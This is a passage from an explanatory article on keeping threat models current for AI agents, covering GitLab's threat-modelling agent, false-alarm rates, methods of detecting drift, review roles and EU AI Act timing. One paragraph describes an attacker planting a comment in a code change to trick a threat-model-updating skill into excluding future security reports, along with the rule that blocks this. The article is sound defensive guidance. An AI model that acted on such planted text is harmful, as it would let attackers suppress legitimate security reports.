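GitLab uses a language-model agent to write and update threat models. An employee confirms each threat before the agent adds it to a new threat model. The feature's team then compares the document with how the feature works, removes false alarms and adds missing threats, and the security team reviews the result. GitLab warns that smaller language models find noticeably fewer threats, but it gives no figures.

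False alarms matter because few code changes affect the threat model. Suppose developers propose 200 changes a month, and four of them require an update. A checker that catches 90% of those four and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce, on average, 3.6 correct alerts and 9.8 false ones. About 73% of its alerts will be wrong, even though it judges most changes correctly. If every alert blocked a release, developers would soon start overriding them.

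A team can estimate these rates for its own product before it relies on such a tool. The team could run the tool on 20 past changes that should have led to an update and 100 that should not have, then count the mistakes in each group. The sample would be too small for precise rates, but it would show whether the tool misses half of the important changes.

An attacker could also mislead the drift checker with text hidden in a code change. Magpie's maintainers list a similar threat to the skill that updates their own threat model. Someone whose security report they rejected might plant a comment claiming that the team had agreed the behaviour was intended, so that the threat model would exclude similar reports in future. The rules therefore don't accept such a comment as grounds for an exclusion, which must cite a claim already in the threat model.

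To compare the methods, suppose that the booking developer skips the update procedure and simply gives the agent full write access:

| Method | What it could notice | What it could miss | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model stored as text | Any edit to the threat model | The new access, if nobody edits the file | Working examples |
| Release checks | A conflict between R7 and the read-only role, if the file contains both | A read-only role that exists only in the file | One vendor's demonstration with a fictional company |
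| Comparison of derived models | The agent's new permission to change bookings | The reason the role was read-only | A talk abstract without measurements |
| Language model that reads the change | The mismatch between the new role and the listed safeguard | Whatever the model overlooks | Descriptions by a vendor and a user, without error rates |

All four methods could fail if the developer changed the role directly in the live database, because no file in the project would change. C1 would still catch the change if the team regularly ran the test against the live permissions. For safeguards this important, a scheduled test probably detects drift more reliably than any of the four methods.

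### Who makes the update, and when to review anyway

Whoever proposes a change is usually the best person to draft the update, because they know what the change is for. ENISA considers that a simple analysis requires knowledge of the product but no special expertise in threat modelling. It expects higher-risk products to need a security specialist too.

The same person shouldn't also decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. GitLab separates these roles by having the feature's team check the threat model before the security team does. It also gives each threat its own task with a deadline and a named owner, who is the project manager until they assign it to somebody else. Trail of Bits suggests either adding the update to the team's task list for each new feature or making one engineer responsible for all updates. A solo developer has nobody to share the work with, so an occasional outside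 review is especially useful.

A team that updates its threat model only when its own product changes will miss some threats. Kohnfelder and Shostack recommend also updating it when an attack on another product reveals a new technique, when a known technique becomes common, or when users turn out to lack the skill that the design assumed. The environment can change too. They give the example of Microsoft's Recall feature, which began to record messages that an app otherwise stores only in encrypted form, even though the app's developers had changed nothing.

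Kohnfelder and Shostack therefore also suggest a periodic review, for example once a year. That seems too infrequent for an agent that relies on outside tools, since some tools change within weeks. A team could run automatic checks of permissions and tool descriptions every night and have people review the assumptions every few months. The human review should also consider small changes together, because ten changes that each seemed too minor for an update may add up to a very different agent.

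Magpie's threat model commits the project to a quarterly security exercise in which testers play the part of attackers. It also lists among its accepted gaps that nobody has scheduled these exercises yet.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require a continuous risk-management process, with regular review and updating, for high-risk AI systems. The requirement was postponed and will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that manages bookings is unlikely to count as high-risk, so its developer would probably have to keep up the reviews without a legal obligation.
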